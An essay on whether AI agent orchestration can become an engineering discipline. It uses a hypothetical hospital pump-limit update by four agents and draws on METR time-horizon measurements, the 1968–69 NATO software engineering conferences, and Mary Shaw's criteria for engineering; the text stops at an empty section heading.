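# What would make AI agent orchestration an engineering discipline

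## What agent orchestration is and where its safety matters

Agent orchestration means designing and running a system in which one or more AI agents complete a task, each with a role, tools, permissions and checks that a developer has chosen. So far, most of it happens in software development, though the technique isn't limited to that field. Many practitioners call it engineering. Programmers have argued over whether their work deserves that name since a NATO conference in 1968, and the argument matters in practice once agents work in places where a mistake can injure someone.

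### Models, agents and harnesses

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. Ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness, does those things. The harness passes the model its instructions, offers it tools, keeps its memory, and limits what it may access and how long it may run. Google Research's abstract *Industrial Agentic Engineering* describes a raw model as "virtually useless" without heavy investment in this layer.

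An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop. The harness sends the model the task. The model replies with a request, say to read a certain file. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model, now working from the longer text, chooses the next action. This goes on until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. Cao (2026), in *Agentic Software*, writes the loop as two assignments:

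a(t) ← M(s(t), m)

s(t+1) ← exec(a(t))

At step t, the model M picks an action a(t) based on the current state s(t) and its memory m, and executing the action produces the next state. Nobody writes the sequence of actions beforehand. Cao points out that in a conventional program, a human has to write every decision rule before the program receives any input, whereas an agent's model generates the decision logic while the system runs.

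This changes what a developer works on, because much of an agent system consists of prompts, workflow rules and policies about when to call a human. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls these "semi-executable" because they shape behaviour as directly as code does, but a model or a person has to interpret them, so they never fully determine what happens.

### One task from plan to release

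An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse types in. Many pumps store limits for each drug. If the nurse enters 50 where the doctor ordered 5.0, the pump's software compares the number with the drug's limits and sounds an alarm or refuses to start.

In a hypothetical hospital, the pharmacy committee has approved new limits for thirty drugs, and four agents have to prepare the new table for the pumps. All four run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and permissions.

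The coordinator agent reads the committee's document and the current table, then writes a plan that covers which drugs change, who does what, and what counts as finished. It delegates the work to two worker agents. The first extracts every new limit, with its unit, from the document, using a search tool. The second writes the resulting list into a draft of the pump table, using two tools. One is a unit converter, needed because the committee wrote some limits in micrograms per hour where the table needs milligrams. The other is a file editor that can open the draft but not the live table.

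The reviewer agent compares the draft with the committee's document, drug by drug, and returns any mismatch to the worker responsible. Once the reviewer finds no more mismatches, the coordinator summarizes the changes for a pharmacist, who approves or rejects the release. The harness sends the table to the pumps only after the pharmacist approves.

Throughout the run, the harness records a trace of each agent's messages, tool calls and results, in order. If the second worker requested the wrong unit from the converter, the trace contains that call.

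If the draft contains a limit ten times too high and the pharmacist misses it, the pumps could run normally for weeks, until a nurse mistypes a dose and no alarm sounds. A limit that is too low is also dangerous, because nurses who keep hearing alarms on correct doses get used to overriding them. The hospital's pumps are therefore a safety-relevant setting, meaning a use in which a wrong action can injure people or seriously damage property, the environment or essential services. Because the term describes the use rather than the technology, it would not apply if the same four agents copied a restaurant's new prices into its tills, where a misplaced decimal point would lead to a refund.

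### Common arrangements

The simplest alternative for the hospital was a single agent with all the tools. Its developer would write one set of instructions, grant one set of permissions and decide when the loop must stop or wait for a person. The agent would extract the limits, write the table and check its own work.

With a coordinator and workers, the developer also has to design the handovers by deciding what each worker receives, what form its results take, and what the coordinator does when two results conflict. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, summarises the pattern as an orchestrator that triggers several model calls and then combines the results, for example from searches of several sources. Many errors can arise in these handovers. If the first worker at the hospital passes on numbers without their units, the second can do its own job correctly and still produce a dangerous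 table.

Some developers drop the coordinator and put the agents in a group chat. Every agent reads and adds to one shared conversation, and a simple rule or another model picks which agent goes next. The developer designs the roles, the turn-taking and the stopping condition, and the agents divide the work among themselves as the conversation proceeds. The hospital's reviewer would then read the workers' reasoning about a doubtful limit before assessing it.

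In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of steps and calls a model or an agent only at certain points. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, which choose their own next step. A workflow for the pumps might go through the thirty drugs one at a time, call an agent to find each limit in the document, convert the units with a conventional program, and stop at the first failed check. The developer designs nearly everything except what the agent does in its step.

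Workflows seem to be the common case in practice. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), which draws on work with dozens of teams, reports that three patterns cover the vast majority of production uses: steps in sequence, steps in parallel, and a loop in which one model evaluates another's output and sends it back for improvement. Anthropic sells the models, so this is a vendor's view of its own customers, but its advice goes against its interest in selling more model calls. Willison quotes the recommendation to look for "the simplest solution possible" and add complexity only when the task needs it.

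Real systems mix these forms. The hospital has a coordinator with workers, a review loop and a fixed gate at the end. Feldt and colleagues describe a similar mixture in a team preparing software releases: prompts that summarise faults, logic that gathers evidence from issue trackers, a test that compares the summaries with known facts, rules for calling in a human, and an office routine for deciding who signs off. They argue that the result depends on how well these pieces fit together as well as on the quality of the code.

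### From "vibe coding" to "agentic engineering"

The first popular name for programming with AI, "vibe coding", referred to an informal way of working. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, used the term in a February 2025 post to describe programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy said he accepted every change the AI proposed without reading it and pasted error messages back in until they went away. Fowler (2026) writes in *Vibe Coding* that software made this way often has problems with maintainability, correctness and security, and would keep the practice for disposable programs with a small audience. Karpathy had not recommended it for much more. A year later, in a post that appears in TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, he recalled that models had been weak enough in 2025 that people mostly vibe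 coded "fun throwaway projects, demos and explorations".

That same week in February 2026, Karpathy suggested calling the professional version "agentic engineering". According to Gutowska's paraphrase in *What is agentic engineering?* (2026), written for IBM, he chose "agentic" because agents write the code while a human directs and checks them, and "engineering" because doing this without losing quality takes expertise that a person can learn and improve. In an April talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy described the aim as "preserving the quality bar of what existed before in professional software". The developer is as responsible for the software as before, but tries to work faster.

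People who use the second term claim to keep the old obligations while agents write the code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, says developers should write a design before prompting, review the agent's changes as strictly as a colleague's, test relentlessly, monitor the running system, and reject any code they cannot explain. *Industrial Agentic Engineering* is bolder, and defines the practice as a "rigorous discipline" in which models carry out long tasks against "verifiable specifications". Engineers give up their stylistic preferences and accept code that passes the automated style checks and tests. When something fails, they repair the agent's tools or prompts rather than the code. The two accounts use one name for quite different obligations, since the first requires a human to understand the product and the second requires the product to pass the tests.

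The name also covers two kinds of work. Karpathy and Osmani use it to mean making software with the help of agents. Cao, who argues that a distinct discipline is emerging with its own concepts, tools and metrics, uses a definition from the company LangChain, in which agents act as "digital team members" with defined roles and shared memory. That is closer to building a system out of agents. The hospital does this too, though its agents produce a table of drug limits and LangChain's produce software.

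None of this shows that the obligations are enough, even when people meet them. Osmani is confident that tests turn an unreliable agent into a reliable system, but also asks for systematic ways to find out whether these workflows produce reliable software, "not just faster software".

### What agents can do in late 2026

The usual yardstick for agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

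p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The paper estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and finds that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. METR needed the new tasks because, as it had warned since May, its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

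A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because today's horizons are far longer than 30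 minutes, this finding matters more for judging early progress than recent progress.

A 50% success rate is the problem for a hospital. The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), and the 99% horizon is h divided by 99^(1/b). If b = 1, for illustration, a 50% horizon of 27 hours becomes under 7 hours at 80% and about 16 minutes at 99%. The 99% figure would be worthless as a measurement. One of the measure's developers, writing for METR (2026), warned that measuring 99% horizons would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty, and that no such benchmark existed. The developer added in the same article that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X, because some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more.

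Agents also do worse where no program can check the answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a new METR task in which models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of them good enough, although the best model came close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on office tasks from the staff of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

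Updating thirty dose limits might take a hospital pharmacist two or three days. The best public models complete software tasks of roughly that length half the time, when a program can check the result. The pharmacist who has to approve the release has a summary of the changes, a trace too long to read in full, and a message from the reviewer agent reporting no mismatches. What would justify relying on such a system?

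## The argument at Garmisch and Rome over programming as engineering

Programmers faced a similar question in October 1968, when the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists from eleven countries to Garmisch, in southern Germany, for a conference on "software engineering". Hardly anyone used the phrase at the time. In their conference report, *Software Engineering*, Naur and Randell (1969) explain that the organisers chose it for being "provocative", because it implied that software needed the kind of theory and practical discipline that older branches of engineering already had. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell (2018) thinks the idea came from the conference's chairman, Fritz Bauer, and says the name expressed "a requirement rather than a reality".

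Computers then filled rooms, and most large programs were written for a single customer. The one everybody was thinking about was OS/360, IBM's operating system (the software that runs a computer and shares it among other programs). E.E. David, a senior manager at Bell Labs, said that according to IBM's head, T.J. Watson, OS/360 had cost over $50 million a year to prepare and had taken at least 5,000 man-years.

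### Garmisch, 1968

The conference report resembles a transcript, but Naur and Randell assembled it from reporters' notes, stretches of tape and papers that participants had sent in, and arranged the material by topic. Randell (1996), in *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports*, calls the result "pseudo-verbatim" and recalls that the speaker Doug McIlroy called it "a triumph of misapplied quotation". The report is therefore more reliable on what people thought than on who was answering whom.

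In their position paper, David and A.G. Fraser warned of a widening gap between what the field promised and what it delivered, at a time when failures were becoming more serious. They wrote that a malfunction could be "a matter of life and death" for individuals, for vehicles carrying hundreds of people and eventually for whole nations. They put much of the blame on the habit of combining research, development and production in one project, so customers who had ordered a product got something closer to an experiment.

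Randell asked whether any of the many good systems were good enough "to have human life tied on-line to them", so that a failure of a few seconds might kill someone. R.M. Graham of MIT thought systems without a live connection could be dangerous too. As he understood it, uncritical belief in the results of a batch computer, which works through jobs in turn and returns the answers later, had contributed to a faulty aircraft design and several air crashes. The hospital with the infusion pumps faces the danger Graham described. None of its agents is connected to a running pump, and the harm would come from people trusting an incorrect table of numbers.

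Several speakers thought programmers worked in the wrong way. Graham said they worked like the Wright brothers, building the whole thing, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. Hollis Kinslow, who had recently left IBM, said he had never seen an engineer build a bridge of unprecedented span, from new materials, for a kind of traffic nobody had seen before, yet IBM had approached OS/360 that way. After 18 years in the business, he wanted "just once" to do the same thing again.

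McIlroy, who ran a research department at Bell Labs, said that programmers "undoubtedly produce software by backward techniques" and ranked them below the more backward parts of the construction industry. He proposed a trade in software components. A programmer who needed to calculate a sine would choose a routine from a catalogue by its precision, robustness, size and speed. The supplier might offer 300 versions by generating them from a few general models, with most of the options fixed before the sale, rather than writing each one separately. McIlroy suggested starting with a pilot plant, perhaps with government money, but said the venture would have failed if it needed outside support for long. Alex d'Agapeyeff, who led a growing software company, doubted the plan would work. He said manufacturers had given more attention to file handling than to any other package, yet hardly any major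 system relied on their standard version alone. He expected smaller components to be even less successful, because fitting each one to many machines and languages would cost more than it saved.

Others distrusted remedies. Doug Ross feared that someone in power would notice the crisis and believe whoever offered an easy solution. Stanley Gill thought the only way forward was to steadily develop the best existing techniques, and he urged those responsible for large projects not to make demands on software "far beyond the present state of the technology" unless they could tolerate the risks. The editors closed two parts of the report with this advice.

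Not everyone shared the alarm. R.C. Hastings of IBM, who worked with about fourteen large OS/360 installations, complained of "an aura of gloom". The users Hastings knew were doing what they needed more cheaply than ever and seemed reasonably satisfied. Ken Kolence, a founder of a company that sold performance-monitoring tools, disliked the word "crisis" because it was emotional. Kolence said payroll and sorting programs were not in crisis, though certain large systems required more than anyone's methods could deliver. J.N. Buxton pointed out that 99 per cent of computers worked "tolerably satisfactorily".

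Buxton offered the figure as an obvious fact that experts forget to mention, not as a rebuttal, and added that the conference was concerned with "the sensitive edge, which is socially desperately significant". Hastings also set some uses apart, calling traffic control and hospital patient monitoring "very explosive" and quite distinct from general computing. The two camps were therefore closer on the facts than their tone suggests, and disagreed mainly about how much comfort to take from the programs that worked. Ross took none, arguing that sound arms and legs do not help a person having a heart attack. A developer who reports today that agents do well on office software offers the same kind of evidence as Hastings, and it is equally little help in judging how agents would do on infusion pumps.

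### Rome, 1969

The second conference, near Rome in October 1969, was supposed to examine techniques in more detail. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) reports that the earlier sense of urgency had faded and that the participants' failure to communicate became so obvious that they spent part of the last day discussing it. Christopher Strachey had heard that the managers of large programs felt like monkeys on show for the theoreticians, while the theoreticians felt that nobody let them speak. He thought both groups deserved some blame. Computer scientists could not show that their methods worked for hundreds of programmers, because no university could run a demonstration project of 500 man-years. Universities instead produced amateur work, without documentation or maintenance, that collapsed when its author left. Some of the large commercial projects, meanwhile, had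 been "quite astonishingly successful".

Everyone at Garmisch had accepted that the name "software engineering" expressed a need, but Randell remembers that some participants in Rome were starting to talk as if the subject already existed. Buxton and Randell disagreed, and wrote in their introduction that the field had acquired its name "perhaps somewhat prematurely".

According to Randell, the organisers of the Rome conference had a hidden agenda to persuade NATO to pay for an International Software Engineering Institute. They had arranged sessions to demonstrate support for it, but the participants were mostly sceptical, and Tom Simpson of IBM responded with a satire called "Masterpiece Engineering".

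In Simpson's story, an international conference meets in 1500 to make the production of art masterpieces scientific. One group is still trying to write down the design criteria for the "Mona Lisa". The conference sets up an institute, which recruits chariot drivers and gladiators, gives them a five-week course of half-days, and tells them to start creating. When their output disappoints, the institute supplies power-driven chisels and automatic paint-tube squeezers. It passes one canvas rapidly from painter to painter, so that the others can think while one paints. It counts brush strokes and marks down anyone who makes fewer than twenty a day. Finally, it decides that the real problem is management and promotes a bright student, L. da Vinci, to take charge of buying the paint.

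The institute in Simpson's joke has tools, training, division of labour and measurement, which all sound like engineering, but no idea what makes a painting good. A company could make the same mistake with agents by counting the tasks they close without knowing what makes the work good.

Buxton and Randell wanted to end their report with the satire, but the organisers talked them out of it. Randell is sure they did so only because it referred to a "Masterpiece Engineering Institute". The plan for the real institute failed anyway. NATO held no third conference, and for about ten years Randell refused to use the term "software engineering" or attend any event that used it.

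Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who wanted programming to become a mathematical activity, was as disappointed as Randell but for a different reason. At Garmisch, he had found the general admission of failure his most refreshing experience in years, since people have to admit shortcomings before they can improve. *Dijkstra's Crisis*, by the historian Thomas Haigh (2010), quotes his trip report on Rome, in which he called the conference "a five-day torture". He complained that the mood now had to be positive and that some participants thought existing software was good enough. Dijkstra saw this as complacency, but some of the optimism may have been based on evidence. The programme included case histories of large systems such as the software supporting the Apollo missions, and Strachey, who did not favour industrial methods, was impressed by several of the projects.

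### Haigh's correction

Many histories tell a simpler story, in which industry and academia met at Garmisch, declared a software crisis and founded a discipline to solve it. *Crisis, What Crisis?* (Haigh, 2010) traces this account through two decades of scholarship. In 1988, Michael Mahoney put the sense of crisis at the centre of software's history. Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray wrote in 1996 that after Garmisch, programming began to turn from a craft into "a real engineering discipline". Nathan Ensmenger later stretched the crisis to cover corporate managers and all kinds of programming.

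By Haigh's count from the participant list, 24 of those at Garmisch came from universities, 10 from corporate research laboratories, 10 from computer manufacturers outside those laboratories, and 5 from software and service firms. Banks, insurers and manufacturing companies employed most of the world's programmers but sent nobody, so the conference had no manager responsible for corporate application programming, such as payroll or accounts. More than half of the 53 full participants had contributed directly to Algol, a programming language that an international group had been developing since 1958. That project was splitting in 1968 over a new version, and Haigh believes the dissidents hoped to preserve their community and its ideas under another name.

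The editors, Buxton and Randell, had described Garmisch quite differently, writing that it covered "the complete spectrum", from ivory-tower academics to people directing really large projects. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025) found "surprisingly substantial industry participation" in 1968, at least compared with the engineering professions of the late nineteenth century. Part of this dispute depends on how one classifies the corporate laboratories. Counting them as industry gives industry 25 people to the universities' 24, while counting them as research means that researchers outnumbered everyone else from the companies by more than two to one.

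Haigh's better evidence concerns what the participants had worked on. OS/360 comes up in 16 paragraphs of the report, more than any other piece of software, yet nobody present seems to have worked on any part of it except the programming language PL/1. Fred Brooks, who had managed the project, was absent. Graham and McIlroy, however, had worked on Multics, another troubled operating system, and several European manufacturers sent managers responsible for system software. Still, the most quotable verdicts on OS/360 came largely from people outside the project.

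The phrase "software crisis" appears only once in the 1968 report, in a linking sentence by the editors. Haigh argues that it spread mainly after 1972, when Dijkstra said in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, that talk of such a crisis had been "blasphemy" until Garmisch brought its "first open admission". This was hardly accurate, since Haigh finds people complaining in print about late and defective software from 1961 onwards. The lecture also predicted that before the end of the 1970s programmers would be able to build the hardest systems of the day with a few per cent of the labour they then took, and "virtually free of bugs". Haigh thinks Dijkstra wanted the crisis to justify replacing most working programmers with a small, mathematically trained elite.

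Haigh is more convincing about the phrase than about the worry behind it. The 1968 report gives several pages to the debate over failing software, and Ross and Kolence both used the word "crisis" in it. The conference also influenced Dijkstra, who in *What led to "Notes on Structured Programming"* (2001) names Garmisch as one of two outside stimuli for the 1969 essay that made "structured programming" famous. It was probably a turning point for researchers who wanted to reason mathematically about programs, but the people writing payroll systems barely noticed. Haigh quotes a 1975 article saying that few data processing managers had even heard of Dijkstra.

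### "Agentic engineering" by comparison

Within a year, people had begun to use the name "software engineering" before the practice justified it, and that gap lasted for decades. Randell quotes David Parnas, a prominent critic within the field, who wrote in 2011 that the most accurate title for software engineers would be "Paid Software Developers". Randell's own example is a project to give England's health service a single set of online systems for records, prescriptions and appointments, covering more than 300 hospitals. The government effectively disbanded it in 2011, when it had met very few of its goals. Packaged software did far better, and Randell gives much of the credit to competition and to thousands of customers who served as unpaid testers. Customers can test a word processor this way, but a hospital cannot let its patients find the errors in a table of dose limits.

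"Agentic engineering" has moved at a similar speed. Karpathy proposed the term as the name for an aim, and within months Google Research was defining it as an existing discipline. Osmani's call for evidence that the new workflows are reliable is much closer to the mood at Garmisch. The programmers of 1968 borrowed the word "engineering" from people who built bridges and aircraft. Developers in 2026 start with more, because they inherit code review, automated testing and decades of experience with large programs. But this inheritance may not fit agents, because it comes from work on programs whose rules humans wrote.

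Haigh's attendance figures support another warning, that the people who declare a discipline may not be the ones who build the systems. This warning applies less today, because Karpathy and Osmani write software with agents and Anthropic's advice on workflows draws on work with dozens of teams, whereas hardly anyone at Garmisch had inside knowledge of OS/360. But today's best-known definitions come from the software industry, often from companies that sell models or agent tools. The current discussion is missing the pharmacists, device manufacturers and regulators who share the decision about the pumps.

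The likely bias has also reversed. Albert Endres, who attended Garmisch for IBM, later suspected that theorists had exaggerated the software crisis to justify their own work. A company that sells agents has little commercial reason to exaggerate how badly they perform, so a hospital should discount the company's optimism, much as a reader of the 1968 report should discount some of its gloom.

At Garmisch, Dijkstra agreed that many systems worked, but said that seeing that some people can do a thing is very different from being able to teach it. The same distinction applies to working with agents now. Karpathy holds that working well with agents is an expertise people can learn. If so, somebody has to write it down so that a competent stranger could use it. The computer scientist Mary Shaw, writing after Garmisch, drew a similar line between a craft and an engineering discipline.

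## What makes a practice an engineering discipline

Shaw, in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, finds that the many definitions of engineering share the idea of creating cost-effective solutions to practical problems by applying codified knowledge, and building things in the service of mankind. Codified knowledge is tested design knowledge, written down so that competent people can apply it without rediscovering it. Berry (1992), in *Academic Legitimacy of the Software Engineering Discipline*, quotes an older version that Shaw helped write, which required the knowledge to be "scientific". The newer wording fits history better, because engineers have often relied on things that worked before anyone could explain them.

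Berry also quotes the definition of the IEEE, a professional body for electrical engineers, which requires a "systematic, disciplined, quantifiable approach". This describes how people work but omits what they know. Simpson's Masterpiece Engineering Institute, which carefully counted brush strokes, would meet this definition but not Shaw's.

### Craft, commerce and science

Shaw thinks engineering disciplines grow out of craft and commerce. In a craft, talented people work by intuition and learn from their failures. Commercial producers add trained staff, set procedures and attention to cost. McConnell (2001) puts the builders of Reims Cathedral at the commercial stage, along with many software companies that achieve respectable quality by hiring carefully and changing familiar practices gradually. Eventually, producers run into problems that trial and error cannot solve, and a science develops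 around those problems.

Science alone does not make the result engineering. STRUCTURE magazine's *Engineering Design* distinguishes scientists, who look for a universal theory, from engineers, who design a particular artefact for a specific purpose. A scientist might discover why language models confuse micrograms with milligrams, but an engineer at the hospital could make the pump table safer without knowing why, by having a conventional program do every conversion.

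Shaw sees it as a sign of maturity when ordinary people can do what once required virtuosos. Most engineering is then routine design. Practitioners solve familiar problems by adapting earlier solutions, and they can analyse a design to predict how the product will behave. If the hospital's agents work safely only because an unusually gifted developer set them up, their design is craft rather than engineering.

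### Bridges up to 1847

Shaw's main example is the bridge. Roman builders made progress through failure and repair. They did not use mathematics to decide a bridge's size or shape, yet their methods lasted until the nineteenth century. Later builders wanted longer spans and lighter structures, and relied on rules of thumb about proportions, such as a fifteenth-century rule that set one dimension of the bridge at a quarter of its height.

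According to Shaw, the hardest problem was finding the right basic concepts, such as force. Good theories of how forces combine and how beams bend came first. Tables of material properties came next, starting in about 1750. Shaw dates the formal analysis of a bridge to about 1850 and a fully worked-out structural analysis to about 1900.

In May 1847, a cast-iron girder in Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester broke under a train, and five people died. Cast iron is strong under compression but weak under tension, and the wrought-iron bars Stephenson had added to the girders did little to strengthen them. Engineers still disagree about exactly how the girder broke. Railway builders had used similar girders successfully on shorter spans. By Shaw's chronology, they had theories and tables but no established way to analyse the whole structure, so they could extend a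 successful design without knowing its limits.

Agent developers extend their designs too. A team whose agents reliably finish two-hour tasks may give the same arrangement a two-day task when a better model comes out. The earlier successes are evidence that the arrangement works, but the team can't tell from them how long a task it can handle.

### What engineers know

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, separates normal design from radical design. Before the jet age, aircraft engine designers took for granted a four-stroke petrol engine with pistons, and knew to arrange the cylinders radially for air cooling and in rows for liquid cooling. This was normal design. It could be very demanding, but the aim was to save weight or fuel, or to gain power. The turbojet was radical design because its inventors could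 not rely on any of these conventions.

*Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, by Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, lists Vincenti's six kinds of engineering knowledge as fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and "design instrumentalities", roughly the know-how of designing. It argues that Vincenti left no proper place for methods, the explicit procedures that engineers learn for tasks such as working out how each part of a design could fail. Some methods compute an answer reliably, while the results of others depend on the user's skill.

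Agent developers have plenty of the second sort, such as Osmani's rules for reviewing an agent's changes. They also have fundamental concepts, including the coordinator with its workers, but much less quantitative data. The pump system is not normal design, despite its settled vocabulary, because it has no long tradition of success and its main component is only a few years old.

### Does software qualify?

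Hillel Wayne, a software consultant, noticed that hardly anyone arguing over whether programmers are engineers had ever worked as another kind of engineer. For *Are We Really Engineers?*, Wayne interviewed 17 people who had worked professionally in both software and traditional engineering. Of these, 15 said software engineering was real engineering. Many added that plenty of people who write software are not software engineers, just as an electrician is not an electrical engineer.

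The interviewees knew both jobs, so their opinion is worth more than most. But they had all moved into software, and may have judged it more favorably than their former colleagues would. Wayne interviewed nobody from aerospace or nuclear engineering, where safety dominates the work.

Shaw is stricter. InfoQ's *Software*, a report on her 2015 talk, gives her verdict as "not there yet", because the field cannot consistently produce systems of the quality the public expects of engineering. Her view is compatible with Wayne's, since he was asking whether programmers do the same sort of work as engineers and set aside whether they do it well. Shaw's question is more useful for a hospital. She sees the greatest need for engineering in systems that run unattended and can fail catastrophically, and expects the need to grow as automation leaves people fewer chances to step in.

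### The case against the engineering ideal

Some programmers reject the ideal itself. Wayne quotes Pete McBreen, who argued in a book on software craftsmanship that engineering suits production, but that the hard part of software is design, since production just means copying a disk. Wayne replies that McBreen's idea of engineering was too narrow. One mechanical engineer told Wayne about a medical device whose handle, a bent wire with plastic moulded around it, took three months to get right.

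In *'It's Engineering Jim … but not as we know it'*, Bryant suspects that the engineering metaphor has become part of the software crisis. He takes up a suggestion by Fred Brooks, who managed OS/360, that developers think of growing software instead of constructing it. *Repetition, Generativity, and Patterns* accepts the ideal but puts it decades or even centuries away, because programmers cannot yet recognise the important parts that repeat.

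Tom DeMarco opened a 1982 book on software measurement with the line "You can't control what you can't measure," but in 2009 he took back much of the book's message. He imagined two projects that each cost about a million dollars, one producing $1.1 million of value and the other more than $50 million. A 20 per cent overrun turns the first into a loss and hardly affects the second. Strict control therefore matters most on the projects least worth doing, and DeMarco concluded that software engineering was an idea whose time had passed. Ganssle (2009), in *The Death of Software Engineering*, disagreed with most of this but found it thought-provoking.

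DeMarco's arithmetic works when the worst outcome is a wasted budget. It doesn't work for the pumps, because the people who gain from a cheaper table are not the patients who receive the wrong dose. His doubts about measurement still apply, since the hospital can easily count the mismatches its reviewer agent reports but would find it much harder to count the ones the agent misses.

In *Splitting the Difference*, Shapiro (1997) concludes from 25 years of professional and trade journals, mostly American and British, that the search for a single best method held software back. Each method came with sweeping claims, which provoked equally sweeping rejections, while progress came from combining approaches. He traces the difficulty to the fact that a tool containing a lot of knowledge about one situation is powerful there but less useful elsewhere. A fixed workflow and a free-running agent fall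 at different points on this trade-off, so a hospital has no reason to choose one for everything.

### Shaw's four characteristics, applied to agents

Shaw lists four characteristics of engineering, and agent orchestration meets them very unevenly.

**Limited time, knowledge and resources force trade-offs.** Agent developers make such trade-offs every day. A reviewer agent adds cost and delay. Long documents are expensive because doubling a text's length quadruples the work a model does to relate its pieces to each other, as *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) explains. But developers don't know how much they gain for what they spend. Nobody can tell the hospital how many wrong limits a reviewer agent will catch for its price, or whether another hour of a pharmacist's time would catch more. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Software Development* (McConnell, 1998) compares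 choosing a level of reliability to choosing materials for a shed or a house, and adds that the choice becomes a moral one when safety is involved.

**The best codified knowledge shapes design decisions.** Agent developers have some knowledge of this kind. They have names for common arrangements, such as planning a whole task before handing out its parts, and a common interface between models and tools, the Model Context Protocol. Connecting 5 models to 40 tools could take 200 separate connectors without a common interface, but it takes 45 implementations of the protocol, one for each model and tool.

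Shaw's lecture gives an example of a more mature rule. If a problem divides into sequential stages, a designer should consider a pipeline, but should avoid one if many parts need access to shared data at the same time. Agent developers mostly lack the second half of such rules, the guidance on when to avoid a design. For example, they have no tested rule for when a group chat will lead a reviewer to repeat the workers' mistake. Researchers have only begun to publish studies that predict how agent teams perform. Hoda (2025), in *Toward Agentic Software Engineering Beyond Code*, asks for basic empirical knowledge, a shared vocabulary and a log of incidents, all of which an older discipline would have.

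**Reference materials make knowledge and experience available.** In *What engineering can teach (and learn from) us*, Wayne recounts that a former mechanical engineer told him how useful *The First Snap-Fit Handbook*, a guide to parts that click together, had been, but couldn't think of a software equivalent when asked. Shaw thinks that handbooks appear too slowly for software, and that developers instead share knowledge through tools, frameworks and online forums, with little guidance on choosing between designs. Agent developers have frameworks and suppliers' guides, but no datasheet that gives, for example, how often a certain model misreads a unit in a scanned table, and under what conditions.

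**Analysis of a design predicts the properties of the product.** Here the gap is widest. Alenezi gives a simple formula for a task of n steps that must all succeed:

P(success) = pⁿ

where p is each step's chance of success and the steps are independent. At p = 0.95, a task of 20 steps succeeds only about 36% of the time. Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound because real errors are often correlated, but correlation can push the other way. If all 20 steps succeed or fail together, perhaps because the source document is either clear or illegible, the task succeeds 95% of the time. The same figure for each step is therefore compatible with a system that usually fails and one that usually works, even before anyone asks whether a later check repairs an earlier mistake.

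A developer can predict some properties of the pump system from its design. The workers' file editor cannot open the live table, and the harness releases nothing without the pharmacist's approval. Both restrictions are ordinary software that an engineer can analyse. But nobody can calculate from the agents' instructions how often the reviewer will miss a limit that is ten times too high. It therefore makes sense to put as much of the safety as possible into the parts that people can analyse.

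### How a model differs from other components

A model's makers train it on a vast amount of text and adjust the whole until it performs well. They do not design its behaviour part by part, so no engineer can point to the part that handles drug units and check it. Bridge builders did not design the inner structure of cast iron either, but they could load a sample until it broke and expect a similar piece to behave in much the same way. A model's success on one set of documents is weaker evidence of how it will handle the next, because its inputs vary in so many respects.

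The supplier can also change the model while the developer's code stays the same. Alenezi argues that an agent system therefore never reaches a stable finished state and needs permanent monitoring. Other engineers have a milder version of this problem. In *We Are Not Special*, a chip designer tells Wayne that new machinery at the factory changes his plans. A hospital could avoid surprise updates by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but it would then have to decide when to replace the model.

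Finally, an agent can behave differently when given the same input. Wayne counts consistency among the few real differences between software and older kinds of engineering. People expect a sorting function to sort a list correctly every time, but physical parts vary. A resistor sold as 5,600 ohms with a 5% tolerance may measure anything from 5,320 to 5,880. An agent seems closer to the resistor than to the sorting function, but it has no stated tolerance. Its errors can also be large. If it confuses micrograms with milligrams, for example, the dose is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

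### Engineering the process instead of the product

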